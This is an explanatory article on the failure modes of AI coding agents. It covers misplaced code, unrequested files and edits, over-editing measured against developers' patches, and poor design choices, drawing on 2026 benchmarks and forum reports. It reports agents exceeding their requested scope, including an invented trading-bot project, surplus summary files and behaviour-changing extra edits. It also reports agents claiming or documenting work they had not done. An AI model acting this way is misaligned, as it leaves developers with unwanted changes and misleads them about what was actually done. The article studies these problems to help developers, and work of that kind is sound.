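If agents misplace code because they don't know the architecture, the obvious remedy is to state it. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tested what happens to the code when a request does this. Agents had to build the server side of a blogging site from scratch. The required behaviour was always the same, and so were the 291 checks of that behaviour. Only the structural requirements changed:

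- Level 0 specified only the web framework, the library that handles requests from browsers.
- Levels 1 to 3 added one, two or three further requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets code handle database records as objects.

The architecture gave each layer its own folder and fixed the direction in which layers could import one another. A separate program checked this, and a run that broke any structural requirement scored zero.

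The table shows the average share of checks passed for five of the ten pairings of harness and model. An asterisk marks models tested on a smaller set of tasks.

| Harness and model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5* | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2* | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
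| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |

Among the eight pairings that passed more than half the checks at level 0, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from level 0 to level 3. The decline was not always steady, and GPT-5.2 regained much of its loss at level 3. Naming a database lowered the share most, by 19.3 points for PostgreSQL and 14.3 for SQLite. The layered architecture lowered it by 9.1 points, and the ORM made little difference.

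The agents mostly followed the prescribed layout. When Dente and colleagues stopped giving zero to runs that broke a structural requirement, no pairing's score changed by more than 2.7 points. The code was largely in the required folders but behaved wrongly, often because of faulty database queries. However, the structural check was fairly coarse. It tested for the four layers and for imports in the wrong direction, so a business rule written inside a request handler could have passed.

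The study doesn't show that developers should avoid specifying an architecture, either. A later paper, *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), points out that Dente and colleagues varied the number of requirements but not their format. And an agent working in an existing project has to fit the project's architecture whether or not anyone has described it. Dente and colleagues also tested this by removing features from finished projects and asking agents to rebuild them. Only GPT-5.2 completed more than half of these tasks, and only in one of the two harnesses. A developer who prescribes a structure should expect to spend more time testing the result.

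### How often code ends up in the wrong place

A search found no measured rate of misplacement alone as a share of all tasks. The nearest figure comes from *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studied skills, reusable packages of instructions that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. The study ran the same tasks with different skills or none, and looked for cases where the agent failed with one skill but could complete the task without it or with another. In 24 of 125 such failures (19.2%), the agent had put its work in the wrong place.

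In one case, the task specified a folder in LangChain, a library for building AI applications, but the agent wrote to a different folder. The run without the failure used the specified path. Dong and colleagues found that agents in these cases often followed the usual layout of a repository or package instead of the path in the task.

The 19.2% is a share of failures that a skill caused, in tasks where an automatic test expected a file in a certain place, not the chance that an agent will misplace a file in ordinary work. This method also misses most everyday misplacement, because the tests pass.

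### Signs of misplacement and first remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new `src` folder at the top of the workspace, or a doubled one such as `src/src` | Wrong base folder | The path in the tool call and the working directory at that moment |
| Two nearly identical files with the same name | The agent read one and wrote the other | A search for the file name across the whole workspace |
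| The agent reports success but the program has not changed | The edits are in another worktree | `git worktree list`, then `git status` in each copy |
| A new file that the task assumed already existed | The agent could not find the original and invented one | Where the original is, and where the new values came from |
| A business rule in a file whose neighbours contain none | The agent read too little of the project | Where similar code is, and what else needs the rule |

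If an agent writes files to the wrong path, the first thing to try is opening the project's own folder in the editor instead of a parent folder that holds several projects. This makes the workspace root and the project root the same, which removes one way for the agent to get the base folder wrong. A reply in the Cursor thread about Sonnet suggested checking this and naming the exact folder in the request. The user said they had already been naming folders explicitly and the problem continued, so that may not be enough. With several worktrees, it helps to have the agent print the repository root and current branch before its first edit. Some harnesses can also block writes outside a list of permitted folders.

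To help an agent avoid choosing a valid path in the wrong module, the developer can point to an existing file as a model, or ask the agent to list everything that uses a piece of code before changing it. Do and colleagues gave agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash written rules and extra tools for tracing references and dependencies, selecting the relevant ones for each task. The share of runs with a reading error fell from 52.2% to 20.7% in one harness and from 59.9% to 43.5% in another. With written rules alone, it fell only to 39.3% and 56.1%.

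A short description of the folder layout is also worth including in the instruction file if someone keeps it up to date. Structural checks can enforce parts of it, and *ContextCov* (2026) describes how to generate such checks from the instruction file, including checks for forbidden imports between layers.

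## Files and changes nobody asked for

An agent can put every necessary line in the right file and still hand over a diff with too much in it. Four kinds of extra material are common:

- documents about the work, such as a `SUMMARY.md` that describes what the agent has just done
- temporary scripts and log files that the agent used to reproduce a bug or try out an idea, and then left behind
- tests and configuration files that the request did not mention
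- edits to unrelated code, such as a renamed variable or a new input check in a function that already worked

The cluttered version of the shop's login limit contained the first two kinds. A developer can usually spot these from the file names and delete them in a minute. Edits to existing code take longer because she has to read each one to check whether the fix depends on it.

### Summary files

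In the forum thread *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, a Cursor user reports that after changing a notification system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 created five Markdown files: an overview with a checklist, a full account of the implementation, flowcharts, a reference for message templates and a deployment guide. The user wanted a few bullet points in the chat and had to delete all five files by hand.

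Other users reported similar behavior. One said Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes kept producing files with names like `FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md` until the user stopped it. Another had watched a Claude model write reports about finished work without having written any code. A third had seen the habit only in Sonnet 4.5, not in earlier Sonnet models or in Opus.

A reply on behalf of Cursor's team called this a known issue with Claude models. It recommended a standing rule that forbids summary files and asks for a brief summary in the chat instead. The user promised to try it and report back, but the thread contains no result. The rule also forbids documentation files in general, so a project that keeps its documentation in Markdown would need an exception.

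### The invented trading bot

In the 2026 thread *Agent hallucinated unrelated trading bot project (created files outside requested scope)*, a developer describes asking Cursor's agent to design an animation engine for Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, and to put the files in `lib/motion_cursor`. The agent instead proposed a stock-trading bot and created files for it in the project, including `broker.py` and `risk.py`. Its output also referred to a folder on a Windows desktop, although the developer was using a Mac. The developer wrote that it felt like being hacked. The project was not in Git, so they had to remove the files one by one.

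Cursor replied that the model had made up both the project and the path, and that no data had leaked from another user's session. It said a real leak would not have produced file names like these, each of which contained the whole Windows path. A Mac accepts such a path as one long file name because it does not treat the backslash as a folder separator.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the names show that the file tool saved whatever text the model gave it, and the model could have supplied the same text if someone else's project had somehow entered its prompt. It is still more likely that the model invented the text, since Cursor says it isolates sessions from each other. But Cursor could not find the session from the request ID the developer supplied, so it had only the developer's description and screenshots to go on.

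The developer had used Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model. Cursor said such inventions are much rarer when the user picks a specific leading model. It called the episode a bug and gave no date for a fix. It also advised starting a new chat for each task and keeping the project in Git, where one command can remove unwanted files.

### Why agents write extra files

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a habit that explains some of the clutter. Claude models sometimes use files, especially Python scripts, as a "temporary scratchpad" before they save their final output. A script lets the agent test a guess about the code by running it, and Anthropic says temporary files can improve the results of coding agents. The scripts become clutter only if the agent doesn't delete them. The guide's August 2025 edition had nearly the same passage, written for the Claude 4 models.

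The second habit is overengineering. The guide says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. It also lists task scope as an area where the newer Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 need their own prompting advice, so the problem probably continued after version 4.6.

Neither passage explains how the models came to behave this way. Part of the difficulty may be that customers want different things. According to the 2025 edition, customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models may now have to ask for it. The same request may come from a developer who would delete five extra documents or from one who would be pleased to receive them.

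### From "NEVER create files" to softer wording

Anthropic has tried to limit file creation through Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before the developer's request. Outsiders know the older wording mostly from unofficial copies, which developers extracted from the program or captured as it ran. In *cchistory*, for example, Zechner (2025) recorded the messages that successive versions of Claude Code sent to Anthropic's servers.

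Each copy shows what one installation sent at one time. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, another unofficial collection, counts more than 500 separate pieces of text, many of which the harness includes only under certain conditions. A line missing from one copy may therefore still have reached other users.

| Date | Wording or change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "NEVER proactively create documentation files (`*.md`) or README files" | Unofficial copy |
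| December 2025 | "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal" | Unofficial copy |
| Early 2026 | "Do not create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal" | Unofficial copy |
| July 2026 | Anthropic explains why it dropped a rule against planning, decision and analysis documents | Official post |

The August wording comes from *Claude Code Output Style Diff*. The general rule against new files appears in *Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14 (Vanilla>Output Style)* and, in full, in *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy from 9 December 2025. The December copy also includes an instruction to always prefer editing an existing file, and a note that the rule covers Markdown files.

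By early 2026, according to *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, "always prefer" had become "generally prefer", and the prompt gave preventing file bloat as the reason. The rule was no longer in capital letters, but it still allowed new files only when absolutely necessary. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), also unofficial, found that Anthropic had already turned several other absolute commands into guidelines in September 2025, when it released version 2.0. The rule against new files stayed in capitals for at least two more months.

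The larger change came with the Claude 5 models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes an old instruction not to create planning, decision or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic says this guidance was wrong for some requests, such as when users had their own preferences about documentation, and that newer models can judge when it applies. It replaced the instruction with one to write code that reads like the code around it. The change was part of removing more than 80% of the system prompt, which Anthropic says caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic does not say whether those evaluations count unwanted files, or whether it also removed the general rule about creating files.

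Anthropic currently suggests that developers who still find leftovers tell the agent to remove any temporary files, scripts or helper files at the end of the task. Claude Code's prompt once contained a similar line, but Zechner found that Anthropic had removed it by version 1.0.67. He guesses that Claude had been deleting things it should have kept. A clean-up instruction does give the agent a reason to delete files, and it relies on the agent knowing which ones it created.

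The guide offers a longer instruction against overengineering, which limits the agent to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". It rules out tidying the code around a bug fix, adding comments to code the agent didn't change, and building helpers for a single use. Anthropic advises testing any advice that names a particular model before applying it to another. How much such instructions help is uncertain. Luo and others found that asking for minimal changes barely reduced the size of patches in whole repositories, although other researchers had more success with single functions.

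### Tracing each change to the step that wrote it

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a November 2026 study by Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, three researchers at Microsoft, cites both of those results. It covers 7,660 runs in which GitHub's Copilot CLI solved its task using one of 18 models. Of these, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, where the agent mostly has to build new features.

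The size of a patch doesn't show whether its extra lines are necessary. The researchers therefore tested the patches piece by piece:

1. They replayed the agent's edits in order and recorded which step last wrote each line. They dropped SWE-bench Verified runs whose replay did not reproduce the submitted patch exactly.
2. They split the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counted as one block.
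3. They labelled the step behind each block according to its purpose, such as reproducing the bug, probing an idea, writing the fix or revising it. Two fixed rules settled the simple cases and a language model judged the rest.
4. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test then failed, the block was needed. If the tests still passed, it was unneeded.

The main measure is the share of needed blocks:

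necessity precision = needed blocks ÷ all blocks

The researchers illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that should return nothing when given empty text but raises an error. An agent fixes the error, but also adds a check on the input's type, adds a line that logs debugging information and renames a variable. It also writes a script to reproduce the error, but deletes it before finishing. Of the four blocks of changes in the patch, only the fix makes the test fail when undone, so the necessity precision is 25%.

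### What the extra changes contained

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the problem. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts everything the agent wrote but only the developer's source code, since SWE-bench keeps the developers' tests in a separate patch. Excluding test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

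| Type of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Comments and formatting | 5% | Not given |

The tests in this table may be useful. SWE-bench resets test files before it grades a patch, so undoing an agent's test edits could never affect the result. Goel and colleagues counted all test edits as extra without judging them. The "Documentation" group includes both pointless `SUMMARY.md` files and changelog entries that the project requires.

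For code, the method can determine whether a change was needed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. This figure is low partly because more than half of the patches had only one code block, which is needed by definition because undoing it brings the bug back. In patches with several code blocks, about a quarter of the blocks were unneeded.

A reviewer can't safely ignore these blocks. The researchers had a language model write short scripts that called the code with and without each unneeded block, and 89% of the blocks they tested changed the program's behaviour. A typical block raised or suppressed an error on some input that the tests did not cover.

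Goel and colleagues found that only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing or probing. Steps that wrote the fix itself produced 83%. Scratch scripts and debugging prints almost never remained in the final patch. Before the main experiments, the researchers had predicted that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging.

This seems to contradict the complaints about leftover scripts, but the study would miss some of these scripts because it counted any file with a name like `test_login.py` as a test, even if the agent had written it only for a quick experiment. It also covers only benchmark tasks that the agent solved, mostly with newer models than those in the forum thread. Still, it suggests that with recent models a developer should worry less about stray scripts than about unnecessary code inside the fix.

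### Agents compared with developers

Developers also write code that no test requires. The researchers graded the developers' own patches in the same way and found that 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified than the developers did. Four models did not differ significantly from the developers, and three, all Gemini Flash models, left more.

That result depends on what counts as a needed block. The researchers also tried two definitions that used the scripts described above to catch behaviour the tests missed.

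| A block is needed if undoing it... | Agents' needed code | Developers' needed code | Models better than developers | Models worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | 11 | 3 |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | 0 | 12 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | 14 | 1 |

The second definition favours the developers because any block in their patch that changes behaviour automatically matches that patch, while an agent's block has to match a choice the agent never saw. But the first definition is too crude. Of the agents' code blocks that were unneeded according to the tests and were checked with scripts, 35% did the same thing as the developer's fix. Another 45% changed behaviour that the developer had left alone, which is probably the best estimate of the share that nobody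 had asked for.

On DeepSWE, 79.7% of the agents' code and 78.5% of the developers' code was needed under the first definition. Two models did significantly worse than the developers, and none did significantly better. The evidence doesn't support the common belief that agents write much more unnecessary code than people do, at least for the code itself, but it doesn't show that they write less either. Human reviewers haven't yet checked whether they would remove the blocks that the method flags.

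### Differences between models

The table shows six of the 18 models. The first three columns of figures are for SWE-bench Verified, and both columns of needed code use the first definition. Each model's figures cover only the tasks it solved, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Tasks solved | Needed code | Patches that edit a test file | Needed code, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
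| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 94.6% | 97% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 92.9% | 12% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 93% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 88.9% | 100% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 78.9% | Over 99% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 76.5% | Over 99% | 74.8% |

Models that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ considerably in how much unneeded code they add. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Models differ even more in how often they add tests. GPT-6 Astra edited a test file in every patch, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in about one patch in eight.

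Choosing a stronger model does not solve the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved had almost no relation to the share of its code that was needed. On DeepSWE, models that solved more of the long tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the rank correlation between tasks solved and needed code was −0.59, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Changing the harness made little difference. Running the same models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and other harnesses changed the average share of needed code by at most 1.6 percentage points.

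### Which extras are worth keeping

Tests are the most defensible kind of unrequested work. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that agents had written and ran several sets of tests on it. The agents' added tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. They also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A team that expects a test with every bug fix would be right to keep most of the agents' tests.

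However, not all of these tests are good. In just over half of the patches with new tests, the agent wrote all of those tests after it had finished the necessary code. Only 8.7% had a log showing a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. Without that sequence, nobody has confirmed that the test would detect the original bug.

Written notes can also be useful. One user in the *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?* thread defended summary files, saying they help the agent remember. For work too long for one context window, Anthropic recommends keeping progress notes in one file and a record of which tests pass in another, so the agent can read them when it starts again. Five documents about one finished change to a notification system don't serve that purpose, and a summary in the chat or pull request description would work just as well.

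A summary left in the repository also goes out of date. An agent that reads it later may rely on it instead of the code, as agents did with written standards in the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues.

Extra code makes work mainly for the reviewer. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that larger changes take longer to review and that the size of a change predicts defects. Unrequested tests can add to this work when they cover unrequested code. In patches that had both new tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. If the developer deletes that code, those tests may fail, and she then has to work out whether she broke something or only removed unneeded code.

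## Design choices the developer would not have made

A developer can delete an unneeded block, but a poor design choice is often part of the code that makes the feature work. In the shop example, removing the second rate limiter would also remove the limit on failed logins. She has to rewrite that limit to use the existing rate limiter or accept the duplicate.

### What these choices look like

The following examples are invented and use the same shop, which stores prices in cents. All of them would pass a simple test of the new feature.

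An agent may write a function that the project already has:

```ts
// src/lib/money.ts, already in the project
export function formatPrice(cents: number) {
  return "€" + (cents / 100).toFixed(2);
}

// src/services/receipt.ts, written by the agent
function priceToText(amount: number) {
  return "€" + (amount / 100).toFixed(2);
}
```

Both functions return the same text today. If the shop starts selling in pounds, someone will probably change `formatPrice`, and the receipts will still show euros. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a patch in which the model added a lot of redundancy by copying code verbatim.

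An agent may also add layers that nothing needs yet. Here the developer asked for free delivery on orders over €50:

```ts
// Written by the agent
interface DeliveryStrategy { cost(total: number): number }
class StandardDelivery implements DeliveryStrategy {
  cost(total: number) { return total > 5000 ? 0 : 495; }
}
class DeliveryStrategyFactory {
  static create(): DeliveryStrategy { return new StandardDelivery(); }
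}

// Enough for this shop
const deliveryCost = (total: number) => (total > 5000 ? 0 : 495);
```

This shop has only one delivery company, so the extra layers make anyone reading the code go through three definitions to find a single comparison. The layers would make sense for a shop with several.

Suppressing an error is more dangerous:

```ts
async function payForOrder(order: Order) {
  try {
    await payments.charge(order.card, order.total);
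  } catch (error) {
    console.log("Payment problem", error);
  }
  await markAsPaid(order);
}
```

An agent might write a payment function that logs a line and marks the order as paid when the bank refuses the card. A test with a valid card would still pass. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found milder cases in pull requests written with Claude Code. In one, the agent had treated failed file operations as warnings, and a later revision turned them into errors that stop the program.

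Finally, an agent may fix one caller when the fault is in shared code. Suppose the shop stores email addresses in lower case, and a customer who types a capital letter can't log in:

```ts
// src/lib/customers.ts, where the fault is
export const findCustomer = (email: string) =>
  customers.find(c => c.email === email);

// src/api/login.ts, where the agent fixed it
const customer = findCustomer(email.toLowerCase());

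// src/api/resetPassword.ts, still broken
const customer = findCustomer(email);
```

The bug report mentioned only the login page, so the agent's test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* calls such patches partial fixes. One patch by Claude omitted the matching code for reading stored data back in. The same study also found models making needlessly broad changes to fix a local problem. Fixing the shared code is not always safe either, because another caller might depend on the way `findCustomer` works now.

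### Testing structure as well as behaviour

A benchmark that only runs the program will miss most of these choices. For *Needle in the Repo* (NITR), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change to make and two hidden sets of checks. The behaviour tests run the program, and the structural checks examine the code for signs of a particular shortcut. A solution has to pass both.

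In case 021, the agent must let users type a filter in a short form, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The project already has code that parses and validates filters, but the request doesn't mention it. A good solution converts the short form into the project's existing representation and passes it on. The structural check looks for signs of a second parser, such as a new call to `std::stoi`, which turns text into a number, or repeated error messages. None of the 23 configurations solved this case.

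Each of the 23 configurations was a model used either through an agent (11 configurations) or by direct calls (12). Across 21 cases, they produced 483 outcomes. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results describe early 2026.

| Outcome | Share of 483 |
|---|---|
| Passed both sets of checks | 36.2% |
| Failed only the behaviour tests | 31.5% |
| Failed only the structural checks | 13.3% |
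| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 8.7% |

The 64 outcomes in the third row had the wrong structure but would have passed ordinary tests. They make up 13.3% of all outcomes and 27% of the 239 that passed the behaviour tests. The second figure matters more to a developer who merges whatever passes the tests.

That figure depends heavily on three cases, which produced 48 of the 64 structural failures. In case 020, for example, the agent has to pass data from one module to the next. In fifteen configurations, the agent wrote a working solution, but the function that passes the data also did checks or additions that belonged in the receiving module.

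Agent configurations passed 53.5% of the cases with a single change, but only 20.6% of those with a series of changes, where each step builds on the agent's earlier code. They did worst at keeping modules from depending on each other unnecessarily, succeeding in 2 of 46 attempts. But Zhu and colleagues tested each type of design problem with only two or three projects, and ran each configuration once per case.

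The agents passed 45.0% of cases, compared with 28.2% for direct calls. They could read the project but not run commands, so they couldn't compile their code and correct it. A normal set-up, in which agents can run commands, would probably raise the overall pass rate, but it would help less with the structural failures, since running the program doesn't reveal a second parser.

### When agents build on their own code

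The projects in NITR start with a sound structure that the agent has to preserve. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose the structure and then has the agent build on it. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous one, without the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do, and the tests are hidden.

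In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that built its first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two signs of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful:

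verbosity = lines that are duplicates or match a wasteful pattern ÷ all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once.

Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (*CC*), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every `if` and every loop. Each function *f* then gets a "mass" that also reflects its length in lines:

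mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

erosion = mass of functions with *CC* above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 36-line function with a complexity of 12, and three 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72, and the small ones have 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 36 together. Erosion is 72 ÷ 108, or 0.67. If the developer splits the large function into two with a complexity of 6 each, erosion drops to zero because no function is above the threshold.

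The researchers ran 15 models. The newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the Claude 5 models and GPT-6 Astra. Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. No model passed every test for any whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, though this measure is strict because each checkpoint also includes the tests from earlier ones.

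Opus 4.7's code for a problem called forge declined over eight checkpoints, as its `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The agent never moved the repeated code into a function.

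Most of the increase in verbosity came from duplicated code, which grew by 96% over the runs. The density of the wasteful patterns barely changed.

### Changes that do not fit the rest of the project

Some design faults are closer to hidden bugs. New code may read a setting that the project never defines, or expect a field called `username` where another file supplies `user_name`. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) is named after such changes, which are sound individually but don't fit together.

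They took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects and had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 336 changes. A program then compared each change with the rest of the project. It found 67 faults, spread over 42 of the changes (12.5%):

- 29 cases where code failed to supply something it had declared, such as a function that promises to return a value but sometimes returns nothing
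- 18 mismatches between files
- 12 settings that the project did not define
- 8 references to packages, functions or modules that did not exist or that the project had not declared

Type checkers, which verify that code uses each kind of data consistently, caught two of the 67. The tests, security scanners and simple text searches caught none.

Showing the models more of the project did not reliably help. They produced 8 faults in 96 changes when given only the task, 24 in 72 when also given ten similar files, and 18 in 72 when given the files that the real fix had needed. The three groups did not contain exactly the same tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Models given more files may also refer to them more often, which creates more chances for a wrong reference. Undefined settings disappeared when the models had the files that the real fix had needed.

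Mothukuri and Parizi checked 20 of the 67 faults by hand, and all 20 were real. For the other 47, they adjusted their program until it stopped reporting false alarms, which is weaker evidence. They also found at least one fault in 35 of 43 real projects written largely by AI. The most common type there was a missing package, but their program assumes a package has the same name in the code and in the package registry. Python code imports PyYAML as `yaml`, for example, so some of those reports may be wrong. The models are also two years old and wrote each change from a fixed prompt, so the 12.5% is a poor guide to a current agent that can search the project and run its code.

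### Requirements the developer left out

A model can also make the wrong choice when there is no project to misunderstand. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 short Python exercises, removed some requirements from each description and kept hidden tests for what they had removed. They then calculated an intent violation rate for each exercise:

intent violation rate = solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden one ÷ solutions that pass the stated test

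The rate averaged 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, and 63.5% for the older GPT-4.1. With so few exercises, the true averages could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

The models wrote five solutions per exercise. In over 90% of exercises, either all the solutions that passed the stated test violated the intent or none did. A model evidently made the same choice each time, so a developer who dislikes an agent's choice is unlikely to get a different one by rerunning the request.

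These were single functions, and the prompt allowed only code in the reply, so the model could not ask a question. The results show what models assume when a request is incomplete, but not how often an agent in a real project would guess wrong.

### What human reviewers reject

Pull requests offer a different kind of evidence, because the people who accept or reject them are responsible for the project. Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers wrote with Claude Code between February and April 2025, its first months on the market. They compared these with 567 that the same developers had written for the same projects without an agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written without an agent.

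Few of the rejections were clearly about design. Of the 92 rejected pull requests from Claude Code, 59 have no explanation. Among the other 33, maintainers rejected two for an unsound design and one for needless complexity. One pull request bypassed the project's own mechanism for serialising data (converting it for storage or transfer). Another added something that the project's themes could already do more simply.

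Design problems are easier to see in what developers changed before merging. They revised 214 of the 475 merged pull requests from Claude Code and restructured the code in 58, about one in eight of those merged. In one case, a reviewer found the same start-up code in several places and moved it into a shared module. Developers revised the human pull requests almost as often (41.5%, against 45.1% for Claude Code). The researchers didn't sort those revisions by type, so it is unclear whether agents' code needed more restructuring than human code.

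*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar lack of comments about design. It analysed 33,596 pull requests by five agents, and maintainers had merged 71.5% of them. The agents date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers sampled 600 rejected pull requests and looked for the main reason for rejection in the 562 they could still open.

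| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No person reviewed it | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 |
| It failed the automated build or tests | 99 |
| The maintainers did not want the feature | 24 |
| The code was wrong | 19 |
| The code was incomplete | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |

"Poor design" is missing from the table because Ehsani and colleagues had no such category. If a reviewer objected to duplicated code, the researchers would have had to file the case under another category, such as wrong code.

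Other reasons for rejection have little to do with the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted 23 pull requests that failed because of the agent's provider, for example when a user had reached a limit on requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found seven reasons that appeared only for agents' pull requests, including reviewers' distrust of code written by AI.

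The merge rate is a poor measure of design because maintainers reject well-designed changes they don't need and merge badly designed ones after repairing them.

### Is it only a matter of taste?

Experienced developers disagree about design, so a benchmark may only show that agents don't share its authors' preferences. Whether this objection is valid for a given check depends on the source of the requirement it tests.

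| What the check requires | Source of the requirement | Human code on the same check |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow view of the data for sorting (Zhu and colleagues, case 006) | The request | Not reported |
| Settings that exist (Mothukuri and Parizi) | The program, which crashes without them | Not reported |
| Reuse of the filter code (Zhu and colleagues, case 021) | The existing code | Not reported |
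| One general `add` function (Zhu and colleagues, case 001) | The researchers' idea of good C++ | Not reported |
| Behaviour missing from the description (Haing and colleagues) | One person's full description | The reference solutions pass by design |
| Low erosion and verbosity (Orlanski and colleagues) | Thresholds and patterns the researchers chose | Much better than agents on average |

The objection is weak for the first three rows. In case 006, the task was to give the sorting step only the data it needs, and six configurations passed the behaviour tests without doing so. The check looks for names such as `SortView`, so it might reject a good solution with an unusual name, though Zhu and colleagues reply that the names follow the project's existing pattern. An undefined setting is wrong regardless of taste. The filter case is less clear because the request does not ask the agent to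 reuse anything, but most teams would object to having to keep a second parser consistent with the first.

Case 001 is much more open to the objection. The agent has to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it works for four types of number. Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote four one-line versions, and they failed the check because it required a single template, a C++ feature that covers all types at once. A template saves work if the project later needs a fifth type, but four short functions are easy to read, and C++'s standard library has long provided separate versions of `abs` for different types. This case accounts for 17 of the 64 structural failures. Without it, the share of working solutions with the wrong structure would fall from 27% to about 22%.

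NITR's choice of design problems also reflects a preference. None of its nine categories covers needless layers, so an agent could score well on NITR and still write the delivery factory in the example above.

Some of the hidden requirements in *DevIntent* are impossible to guess. One exercise asks for a sorted list, but the hidden test expects descending order if the first and last numbers add up to an even number. Another asks for the unique elements of a list and expects them in ascending order, though keeping the original order would be just as reasonable. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that each description reflects one person's judgement. The reference solutions all pass, but only after the researchers corrected the tests, so this result doesn't show how well a human programmer would do with the shortened description.

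*SlopCodeBench* is the only one of these benchmarks that also measures ordinary human code. Orlanski and colleagues collected 473 Python projects, ranging from hobby work to major frameworks. The table compares these projects with code from agents that received only the specification, and with code from GPT-5.5 after a prompt that listed wasteful and overengineered habits to avoid.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
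|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents, average | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 with the list of habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 |

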